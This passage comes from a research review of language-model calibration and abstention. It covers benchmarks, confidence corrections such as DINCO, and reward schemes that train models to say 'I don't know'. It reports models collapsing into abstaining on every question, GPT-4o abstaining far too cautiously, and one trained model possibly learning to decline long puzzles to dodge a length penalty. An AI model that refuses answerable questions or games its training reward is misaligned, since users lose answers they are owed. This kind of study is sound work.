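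The results are hard to interpret because the example messages end by asking the model to rate the claim "accordingly", which is an instruction as well as an opinion. A model could obey it without changing its estimate of the evidence. Asking the model what rating the assessment's authors gave would help to separate obedience from a change in confidence.

### Answering when the input doesn't settle the question

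Retrieved documents can make a model more likely to answer even when the documents don't contain the answer. Joren and colleagues measured how often three models abstained with and without documents.

| Model | Abstentions without documents | Abstentions with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Some of this fall is desirable, since many of the documents contained the answer. But models also gave many wrong answers when the context was insufficient, and on one of the three question sets more than half the questions lacked sufficient context.

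Models correctly answer 35–62% of questions whose context is insufficient, so abstaining on all such questions would lose those correct answers. Joren and colleagues combined the answering model's confidence with a separate model's label of whether the context was sufficient, and used the result to decide which answers to withhold. In some settings, this raised accuracy on the remaining answers by 2–10% compared with using confidence alone, so the label held information about the documents that the model's confidence did not reflect. The label gave no improvement for Gemma on the hardest question set.

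*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention on a much larger scale, with 20 models, 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, but the dog's weight is missing. Others have no known answer, rest on a false premise, call for an opinion, are unclear or concern events after the model's training.

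Three of the datasets come close to the procedure described above. To build them, Kirichenko and colleagues took mathematics and science problems and deleted the information before the final question, so the same question appears with and without the facts needed to answer it. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. A model that always abstained would have perfect recall, but the models tested seldom abstained on questions they should have answered.

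Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of famous unknowns to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. Two models trained to reason step by step abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. When one of them was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

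The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. In such cases the failure occurs when the model writes its answer, after it has detected that evidence is missing. This fits the earlier finding that training only on correct answers makes refusals rarer.

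A system message describing when to abstain improved recall without significantly reducing precision, so some of the failure came from the instructions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the grader was a small language model that agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Abstention is also a coarse measure of confidence, because a model can become much less confident and still answer.

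### Copies of one source

Independence is the least obvious of the five properties, because three copies of a report can look like three confirmations. Little direct evidence existed on whether models discount copies until two studies from November 2026 tested it.

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) asked four models to judge 80 claims true or false. The claims were all false statements about invented people, supported by news reports from invented outlets. Without a report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims.

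| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmations, and the note made no significant difference. Phi4 accepted 93% of the claims when the three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports, so length doesn't explain its result. The outlets' names also mattered, since acceptance fell to 0% for Llama and 62% for phi4 when all three copies came from one outlet.

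Gemini 2.5 Pro did respond to the note, but too strongly. Three copies of one report provide no more evidence than the report itself, so acceptance should have returned to about 64%. Instead the model accepted none of the claims and also stopped accepting true ones. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning rather than counting sources.

True-or-false answers can't show whether a model discounts by the right amount. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, asked for probabilities in a setting where they could calculate the correct one. Something is in state 0 or state 1, and two sources each send three reports about it. Each report is right 65% of the time. The prompt gives a value, δ, for how strongly errors within a source are correlated, from 0 (independent reports) to 1 (reports that always agree).

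The effect of δ is clearest when the odds start even and one source gives three reports that agree. If the reports are independent, they multiply the odds by (0.65/0.35)³, or about 6.4, which gives a probability of 86%. If the source's reports always agree, the probability stays at 65%, the same as after one report. The table gives the cases in between as an equivalent number of independent reports. The probabilities for Claude Haiku 5.5 are approximate because they are calculated from the average weight it gave such a source.

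| δ | Reports the source is worth | Correct probability | Reports counted by Haiku 5.5 | Probability this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% | 3.91 | 92% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% | 2.64 | 84% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% | 2.18 | 79% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% | 2.91 | 86% |

Haiku overcounted at every level, most of all when the extra reports were worthless. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right, with weights within 0.002 of the correct ones at the two middle levels. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the starting odds.

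So current models can discount dependent sources very accurately, at least when the prompt gives them the numbers. It isn't clear how much of the difference between the models comes from ability, because Opus and Sol could reason before answering, while Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off.

Telling the model to count each source once is a common remedy, but it can make the model's estimates less accurate. When δ was 0, three reports from one source were as informative as reports from three sources. Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly and so discarded useful evidence, which raised their average squared distance from the correct probability by 0.044. The same instruction made Haiku's estimates worse at δ = 0 and better at δ = 1.

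No instruction can make up for missing information about where reports come from. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no rule based only on the reports can be right both when they are copies and when they are independent. If two matching reports are each 65% reliable, the correct probability is 65% if they are copies and 78% if they are independent, even though the reports look the same in both cases. A fair test of independence must therefore include some sign of where the reports came from. A model also has to judge whether to trust that sign, since *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a claimed source changes how much weight models give evidence even when nothing in the conversation confirms it.

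Researchers have largely not tested whether a model can work out the dependence between sources for itself from ordinary text. Shao and colleagues stated it as a number, and Metales and colleagues stated it in a note or a table. In real news, the only clue may be that three articles quote the same spokesman. Copying is common in news. Metales and colleagues linked 18.9% of 200,000 articles to a near-copy at another outlet, and their text-matching method caught none of the copies that a language model had reworded.

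The evidence on the other properties is also thin for the strongest current models. Kim and colleagues used models from 2024, Koneru and colleagues used none above 32 billion parameters, and Nazzal's cases were too easy for GPT-5.5. None of these studies varied all five properties on the same questions, so their results don't show which kind of weak evidence models handle worst. Some natural material for testing independence already exists. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* describes 100 pairs of articles that two of its authors labelled as independent reports of the same event, and 63 pairs they labelled as coming from the same source. A tester could show a model one article from a pair, then both, and compare how much its confidence rises in the two groups.

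## Separating evidence from plausibility in a model's own probabilities

Varying the evidence can show that a model's confidence is wrong, but it doesn't correct it. One way to correct it without retraining the model is to find and remove the part of the probability that is unrelated to truth.

### What goes into an answer's probability

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) describes a leading model that was 93% confident that Geoffrey Hinton received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The award went to Michio Sugeno. Hinton's name is far more common in writing about AI, so it is the more plausible text.

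Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that what the model has learned about the award favours Sugeno by 3 to 1, but that it produces Hinton's name nine times as readily whenever a question calls for a computer scientist. If the two effects multiply, the odds are 9 to 3 in favour of Hinton, and he gets 75% of the probability. Dividing out the factor of nine would give Sugeno the 75%. (Some preference for famous names is reasonable, because famous people do win more awards. The mistake is giving fame too much weight.)

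Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, measured the effect with multiple-choice questions. They kept each question and its right answer fixed and changed how famous the wrong options were, judging fame by Wikipedia page views. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 65.1% right when the wrong options were chosen at random, 58.7% when the wrong options were all more famous than the right answer, and 67.3% when they were all less famous.

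The study's results for small open models are less convincing. Llama-3-8B scored between 44.9% and 45.5% in all three versions. Abdallah and colleagues emphasise a correlation of −0.89 between being right and choosing a famous option, but the design largely guarantees this, because when the right answer is the least famous option, every wrong answer is more famous. Hu and colleagues found the reverse in their questions about pairs of scientists, where the wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions but in only 45% to 57% of the errors. Fame can therefore pull a model towards a wrong answer, but it doesn't always do so.

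Different wordings of an answer also split its probability. Many methods avoid this by showing the model an answer and asking whether it is correct. They then use the probability of the token "Yes" or "True" as the confidence, which researchers call P(True).

But the question itself can raise the confidence. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this suggestibility. A model that has no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. This is partly rational, because people who mention a date often have a reason for it. Deference to the user can't be the whole explanation, though, because confidence is even higher in answers presented as the model's own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* attributes this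 to an assumption that the model wouldn't have given an answer without being confident in it.

### Rivals that the model invents

High confidence in several incompatible answers is a warning sign. Wang and Stengel-Eskin have the model produce an answer and a set of rivals, ask for its confidence in each one separately, and compute

corrected confidence = f(answer) / max(1, β)

β = f(answer) + the sum of w × f(rival) over the rivals

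Here f is the confidence before correction and w is a weight between 0 and 1. A small separate model supplies the weights, which are low for rivals that repeat one another or don't contradict the answer.

The formula assumes that suggestibility inflates the confidence in every candidate by the same factor. The uninflated confidences should add up to 1, so the inflated ones add up to the factor, and dividing each one by this total undoes the inflation. If the total is below 1, the formula leaves the confidences unchanged, because the list may have missed the answer to which the model assigns the most confidence.

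One TriviaQA question asks what Carla kept in her cello case in *The Living Daylights*. Qwen3-8B answered "A gun" and produced nine rivals.

| Candidate | Confidence | Weight | Contribution to β |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gun (the answer) | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| A bomb | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A stash of drugs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A set of keys | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| A jar of spiders | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
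| A jar of pickled gherkins | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| A jar of pickles | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A jar of honey | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| A secret weapon | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A pair of binoculars | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The total is about 5.9, so the corrected confidence is 1.00/5.9 = 0.17. The two pickle answers count roughly as one, and "a secret weapon" adds little to the total because a gun could be a secret weapon. The reference answer is "a machine gun", so the correction lowered the confidence of a nearly correct answer. But the model gave a bomb an equally high probability, so its original confidence did not reflect knowledge of what was in the case.

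Larger models do this too. GPT-4.1 answered 2 when asked how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia (the correct number is 3). It stated 100% confidence in eight of the numbers from 1 to 10 and 80% in the other two when asked about each separately. The correction cuts its confidence in 2 from 100% to 10%. Asking about all ten numbers in one prompt could hide the problem, because the model can use arithmetic to make its percentages add up to 100%.

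The full method, DINCO, averages the corrected confidence with the share of sampled answers that agree. The table compares it with other signals on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and about 1,000 from SimpleQA.

| Signal | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.149 | 0.819 | 0.263 | 0.800 |
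| Agreement among samples | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| P(True) corrected with rivals | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |

Averaged over the models tested, DINCO's ECE was 0.077 lower than the best baseline's on TriviaQA and 0.092 lower on SimpleQA. It was also 0.055 lower on claims from generated biographies. DINCO used five rivals and five samples for each question, and on TriviaQA 100 samples without rivals didn't match it. Without the weights, the ECE of the corrected P(True) rose from 0.171 to 0.358.

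DINCO's gains are smaller when only the model's text is available. With GPT-4.1 in that setting, DINCO had an ECE of 0.161, still better than agreement among samples. But its AUROC was only 0.605, against 0.750 for agreement, so agreement would have been the better signal for deciding which answers to check.

In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) tested DINCO on four small models and 2,000 questions. It had a lower ECE than stated confidence on three of the models, including Phi 3.5-Mini, where ECE fell from 0.251 to 0.110. On Gemma 2-2B, ECE rose from 0.256 to 0.408 and accuracy also fell. A simpler correction, which compared P(True) across rivals without the weights or extra samples, brought Gemma's ECE down to 0.141. Comparing P(True) across rivals therefore seems more reliable than the full procedure, though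 the simpler correction did worse than stated confidence on Qwen 2.5-3B, another of the small models.

### Alternatives in the prompt

People become less overconfident when they have to think about how they could be wrong. The psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston described this technique, "consider the opposite", in 1984. Chhikara adapted it by asking models to choose from the right answer and three plausible wrong ones, written by GPT-4o-mini, and to give their confidence from 0 to 100.

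The baseline was the same question without options. The study covered nine models and three question sets: all of SimpleQA, 2,922 questions from FaVIQ and 1,000 from TriviaQA.

| Model and question set | Accuracy, without → with options | ECE, without → with options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 35% → 73% | 0.450 → 0.037 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SimpleQA | 8% → 47% | 0.750 → 0.320 |
| GPT-4o, FaVIQ | 56% → 81% | 0.315 → 0.036 |
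| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 67% → 79% | 0.221 → 0.113 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 90% → 96% | 0.071 → 0.083 |
| GPT-4-turbo, TriviaQA | 90% → 95% | 0.025 → 0.048 |

Most of the large apparent improvement in calibration probably came from easier questions. The options always included the right answer, as the prompt guaranteed, so even a blind guess would be right a quarter of the time.

If GPT-4o-mini was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was roughly its accuracy plus its ECE. On SimpleQA, that puts its average confidence at about 83% without options and 79% with them. Adding the options raised its accuracy by 39 points but lowered its estimated confidence by only about 4. The two largest GPT-4 models had little accuracy left to gain on TriviaQA, and their calibration there got slightly worse with options.

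A user who doesn't know the answer can't put it in the list, so in practice the model has to supply the alternatives. One way is to ask it for several best guesses, each with a probability. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* includes this method as a baseline. Compared with asking for one percentage, it lowered ECE from 0.226 to 0.146 for Llama-3.2-3B but raised it from 0.310 to 0.341 for Qwen3-8B. For questions about medical images, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports that no other way of prompting for a stated confidence consistently improved calibration.

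Looking for faults is closer to the original technique. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents had to search for bugs in completed programming work before estimating the chance that it was correct. This lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for a GPT model and from 0.37 to 0.24 for a Claude model. The instruction didn't make the programming tasks easier, so this is better evidence that considering the opposite can change confidence. Ranking improved for the Claude model (AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64) but not for the GPT model, and the cost per task rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

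*CaliDist* (2026) tests a model's confidence by suggesting a rival answer, for instance by saying that Wikipedia supports it. It uses any change in the model's response to judge how reliable the original answer was.

### The same claim under "true" and "false"

*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) introduces Contrastive Factual Evidence, a method that measures the probability a model assigns to the wording of a claim after a phrase such as "The following statement is factually true:" and again after "The following statement is factually false:". The method does not ask the model to judge whether the claim is true.

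The method follows from Bayes' rule. For a claim y,

P(true | y) / P(false | y) = [P(y | true) / P(y | false)] × [P(true) / P(false)]

The first bracket is the likelihood ratio of the claim's wording, and the second is the starting odds. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds that y is true = log P(y | true) − log P(y | false) + log starting odds

Nobody knows the real probabilities on the right-hand side, so the method substitutes the model's own. If the model's log-probability is off by e₁ under the "true" condition and by e₀ under the "false" one, the difference between the two log-probabilities is off by e₁ − e₀. A rare name lowers both log-probabilities, and if it lowers them equally, its effect cancels.

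Invented log-probabilities for the award question illustrate the effect. If the starting odds are even, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the difference between the two log-probabilities.

| Claim: who received the award in 2010 | After "true" | After "false" | Difference d | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | −12.0 | −11.5 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Michio Sugeno | −17.0 | −18.1 | 1.1 | 75% |

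After "true", the Hinton sentence is about 150 (e⁵) times as probable as the Sugeno sentence. The contrast still favours Sugeno, because only his sentence becomes more probable when the prompt calls it true.

Srey and colleagues also prove a bound on the remaining error. If e₁ and e₀ have the same mean, the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, and the starting odds are right, the root-mean-square calibration error (not ECE) is at most σ√(1 − ρ)/(2√2). With σ = 1, the bound falls from 0.35 at ρ = 0 to 0.11 at ρ = 0.9. The proof doesn't show whether the errors in real models are that strongly correlated, which would have to be measured.

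The experiments used 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages, on subjects such as cities and chemical elements. The models had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. These are the averages over the eight languages for the contrast and two of its nine baselines.

| Method | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the statement | 0.129 | 0.264 | 0.567 |
| P(True), scaled against the probability of "False" | 0.206 | 0.269 | 0.694 |
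| Contrast between conditions | 0.115 | 0.241 | 0.689 |

Subtracting one log-probability from the other helps to separate true claims from false ones. The difference had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.60 to 0.63 for the log-probability under either condition alone.

The calibration result is weaker than it looks from the average, because token probability had a lower ECE than the contrast in six of the eight languages. The contrast had a lower average ECE because of Hindi and Thai, where its AUROC was only about 0.6 and its Brier score was close to 0.25, the score for giving every answer 50% confidence.

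One likely reason is that the method divides the difference by the number of tokens in the claim. If the Sugeno sentence has ten tokens, 1.1 becomes 0.11, and the confidence falls from 75% to 53%. Half the statements were true, so confidences near 50% kept ECE low.

The test also used the correct starting odds that a statement was true. When Srey and colleagues changed the share of false statements but still assumed even odds, ECE rose from about 0.1 to as much as 0.4. Correcting the odds reduced it to as low as 0.04, but a developer rarely knows what share of a chatbot's claims is true.

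The contrast also worked less well on instruction-trained models with a chat format, which are the kind people use. AUROC was 0.65 on these models, compared with 0.74 on base models. The method needs token probabilities for text that the user supplies, so it can't be used on models whose makers reveal only the replies.

### Missing knowledge and shared falsehoods

All three corrections rely on what the model has already learned. If it has learned nothing about someone's birthday, perhaps because the date appeared once or never in the training data, comparing rival dates can show that it has no evidence favouring one date over another. The model can then abstain, but rescaling its probabilities won't produce the correct date.

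A model's probabilities can contain some information about the right answer even when the model is confident in a wrong one. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers that models gave a probability of at least 0.95. On TriviaQA, which mostly covers well-known subjects, the first token of the right answer was among the model's five most probable tokens more than half the time. For obscure subjects it usually ranked much lower, so a list of the model's most probable alternatives would probably omit the right answer.

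A falsehood that the model has learned thoroughly is harder to catch. Suppose a model has learned the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. It gives 95% to "10%", 3% to "20%", 2% to "50%" and 5% to "all of it". These add up to 105%, so comparing rival answers lowers its confidence only to 90%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin expect misconceptions to produce the same totals as correct answers. Showing the options in the prompt gives the model no new reason to reject the myth. If the training text mostly presents the myth as fact, a sentence stating it will be more probable after "true" than after "false". The contrast might do better on myths that often appear in lists of common misconceptions, but *Truth in Contrast* didn't test this.

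*HACK* (2025) found high certainty in 9% to 43% of wrong answers to questions that the models could otherwise answer correctly, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models make these high-certainty errors consistently across settings and that existing remedies do little to reduce them.

Comparing rival answers can still help with misconceptions on average. TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to elicit common false beliefs. On its multiple-choice version, Hedna and colleagues found that the simpler correction gave Gemma 2-2B an ECE of 0.104, compared with 0.267 for its stated confidence. The test supplied the rival answers, including the right one, but in ordinary use the model would have to generate the right answer itself.

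## Teaching a model to abstain with a fixed penalty

A better confidence estimate helps users only if the model acts on it, answering when its chance of being right is high enough and abstaining otherwise. Developers can ask for this in the prompt, which takes almost no effort, or train the model with a reward that subtracts points for wrong answers.

### Payoffs in the prompt

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a prompt that asked the model to state its confidence, told it the score for each outcome, and added five norms about honesty, humility and evidence. In the main version, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. If p is the probability of being right, answering scores 2p − 1 on average, which is more than 0.4 when p is above 0.7.

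After every abstention, the researchers asked the model for its best guess to see which answer it had withheld. A model that abstains at random withholds right and wrong answers at the same rate, while one that abstains usefully withholds mostly wrong ones.

The table gives approximate results for GPT-5 mini per 100 questions from PopQA, a set with many obscure facts. The last three rows each show results with one part of the prompt removed.

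| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| I-CALM, all three parts | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Without payoffs | 43 | 33 | 24 |
| Without norms | 39 | 29 | 32 |
| Without stated confidence | 18 | 7 | 75 |

The full prompt prevented about 9 right answers and 32 wrong ones. The payoffs did the most to make GPT-5 mini abstain, while stating a confidence kept it from abstaining on nearly everything. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama-3-8B reacted less to the payoffs and improved most when the norms were added. With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini still answered too often. It should have answered only when its answer was at least 70% likely to be right, but only about 64% of its answers were right.

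Almost all the effect of the payoffs came from the reward for abstaining. Raising the announced penalty from 1 to 100 points left the share of wrong answers among those given at about 42% (these figures match the version without norms). Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points cut that share to 28.5%. With 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a correct answer, a model that maximised its score would never answer, but GPT-5 mini still answered about two-thirds of the questions it could get right. So it was probably reacting to the emphasis on abstaining rather than calculating an expected score. This may also explain why other studies, which varied only the penalty, found so little response.

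A program can instead do the calculation and withhold answers whose stated confidence is too low. On GPT-5 mini, this gave 18 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 20 for I-CALM, when both methods answered the same number of questions. I-CALM did better on the other two models.

Wang and colleagues applied such a cut-off to Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 and above. GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from −0.52 to −0.17. Both models would still have scored higher by never answering. Telling the models to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

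### Whether confidence drives abstention

If models don't act on their stated confidence, their abstentions might be unrelated to confidence. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten as multiple choice with four options. They first required GPT-4o to pick an option, then gave it the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining and a warning that it was better to be safe than sorry.

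GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its first-round confidence, based on token probabilities, predicted which ones. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or any other measured factor. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

To test whether a model's confidence affects how often it abstains, the researchers changed the confidence inside another model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the network's internal activity over 25 high-confidence questions and over 25 low-confidence ones, and took the difference. They then added or subtracted multiples of this difference while the model read new questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without any adjustment, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

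Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to the change in confidence and 26% to a change in how readily the model abstains at a given confidence. This split is less certain than the main result because their measure of the change in confidence includes the probability of the abstention option, which is close to the outcome they wanted to explain.

They also told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it still abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. Gemma hardly abstained at all until the researchers reworded the instruction. Confidence therefore influences abstention, but the cut-off is often in the wrong place and depends on the model and the wording, though training might move it.

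### Warnings that models ignored

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) first tested whether warning a model about penalties was enough to make it abstain. They used 11 leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They told each model that it would earn 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, depending on the version of the prompt. A control version didn't mention points.

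On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models almost never abstained at any penalty. On MedQA, which has 1,273 medical exam questions, no model ever abstained, although 6% to 36% of the answers were wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that is wrong 6% of the time loses about 5 points per question on average.

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was a partial exception. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-Chat's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. At that penalty a model should be 99% sure before it answers, so even these rates were much too low.

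Most of the models got 85% to 96% of the GSM8K problems right, so answering every problem was easily justified at a penalty of 1. The high penalties are what test whether a model abstains when it should. Some models answered even when their reasoning mentioned the risk. On an ambiguous problem about two salaries, DeepSeek-V3's reasoning mentioned the ambiguity and the 5-point penalty and concluded that "I don't know" was the safest reply, but the model then gave a wrong number.

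### The penalty as a training reward

Mohamadi and colleagues' remedy, Reinforced Hesitation, applies the penalty during training. A correct answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. Since λ is the same error penalty as L, the threshold is also the same, and answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being correct is above λ/(1 + λ).

Suppose the model replies to one question eight times, giving five right answers, two wrong answers and one abstention. The training algorithm, like GRPO, reinforces replies that score above the group's average and discourages the rest.

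| Reply | Reward at λ = 1 | After subtracting the average (0.375) | Reward at λ = 9 | After subtracting the average (−1.625) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (five replies) | 1 | +0.625 | 1 | +2.625 |
| Abstention (one reply) | 0 | −0.375 | 0 | +1.625 |
| Wrong (two replies) | −1 | −1.375 | −9 | −7.375 |

When the model answers this question, it is right five times out of seven, or 71%. That is above the 50% threshold for λ = 1, so training makes the model less likely to abstain. It is below the 90% threshold for λ = 9, so there training makes the model more likely to abstain. Right answers have a positive result in both cases, so training can still make the model more accurate.

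Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on logic puzzles about five to seven people. Each person is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones, and the model has to work out who is which. They trained six versions, with λ set to 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20. The table shows three of them, with figures calculated from the published results. The last three columns give the score per 100 puzzles at different penalties.

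| λ in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at penalty 0 | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.7% | 16.0% | 0.3% | 84 | 68 | −60 |
| 1 | 77.5% | 3.0% | 19.5% | 78 | 75 | 51 |
| 5 | 65.9% | 0.6% | 33.5% | 66 | 65 | 61 |

Each version does best in one column because training gave each a different cut-off. The version with λ = 0 suits puzzles where a wrong answer does no harm, perhaps because a program can check it instantly. Moving from λ = 1 to λ = 5 gives up 11.6 right answers to avoid 2.4 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if an error loses more than about 5 points.

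The abstentions were also well placed. Versions with moderate penalties declined 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. But the model may partly have learned to decline puzzles that need a long solution, rather than those it was unsure about. Replies were limited to 4,096 tokens, and any that ran over lost 1.5λ points. Before training, about 90% of the replies to hard puzzles hit the limit.

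### Using several models in sequence

When a model abstains, the question can also be passed to another model. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each puzzle to the λ = 10 version first. If it abstained, they tried the versions with λ = 5, 2, 1 and 0 in turn until one answered. This sequence got 88.1% of the puzzles right, more than any single version, and used an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle.

It also got 11.5% wrong, because the last version answers nearly everything. At a penalty of 9, the sequence would score about −15 per 100 puzzles, compared with 61 for the λ = 5 version alone. Someone who needs few errors would do better to stop the sequence early and either accept the remaining abstentions or pass those puzzles to a person.

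Asking the same model again works in a similar way, since a new attempt may follow a different line of reasoning. With up to 64 attempts per puzzle, the λ = 1 version raised its share of right answers from 77.5% to 92.5%, while wrong answers rose from about 3% to 7%. The extra answers were right about 79% of the time, so they are worth having at a penalty of 1 but not at 9. Taking a majority vote among 64 replies raised right answers only to 79.5%, because most votes on difficult puzzles were still "I don't know".

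### Collapse into answering or abstaining on everything

With λ = 20, the puzzle model ended up abstaining on every puzzle. With λ = 10, its abstention rate rose to roughly 90% about a quarter of the way through training, then settled at around 40%.

A large penalty is risky early in training, when the model still makes many mistakes and abstaining earns more reward than answering on almost every question. If the model abstains in all eight replies to a question, every reward is 0 and equals the average, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. The λ = 10 version presumably recovered because it still gave some answers, and enough of them were right.

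Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, show how sensitive the outcome can be to the reward for abstaining. They trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the abstention reward. The threshold in the table is the chance of being right above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

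| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Qwen changed gradually, but Granite went from never abstaining to always abstaining. This was only partly a failure of training. Granite was right less than half the time, so at a threshold of 65% most of its answers weren't worth giving. But at the 50% threshold, about 71% of the answers it gave were right. Had it kept that behaviour when abstaining earned 0.3, it would have averaged 0.324 points per question, compared with 0.3 for always abstaining. Such a small difference gives training little reason to preserve the good answers. (The test set had only about 100 questions, so these figures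 are rough.)

On competition mathematics, where Granite had to write its own answers, it collapsed in the opposite direction and stopped abstaining. Before training, it said "I don't know" on 0.03% of the problems. Training with an abstention reward of −0.25 reduced this to zero. Jha and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration, since the algorithm can't reinforce a reply that almost never appears among the samples.

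They tried to fix this by first training the model to imitate examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, the model abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems. It got 35% right and 26% wrong, whereas the version that never abstained got 66% right and 34% wrong. Starting this way therefore lost 31 points of right answers to avoid 8 points of errors, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is about 4 or more.

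### TruthRL and Abstain-R1

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of reward, with λ = 1, to train models on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents. The model may neither know the answer to a question nor find it in the documents.

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) studied questions that can't be answered from the information given, such as one that asks for x² + y without defining y. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. Leaving aside a point for correct formatting, the rewards were quite different from TruthRL's.

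| Reply | TruthRL | Abstain-R1, answerable question | Abstain-R1, unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1 | +1 | – |
| Wrong answer | −1 | 0 | 0 |
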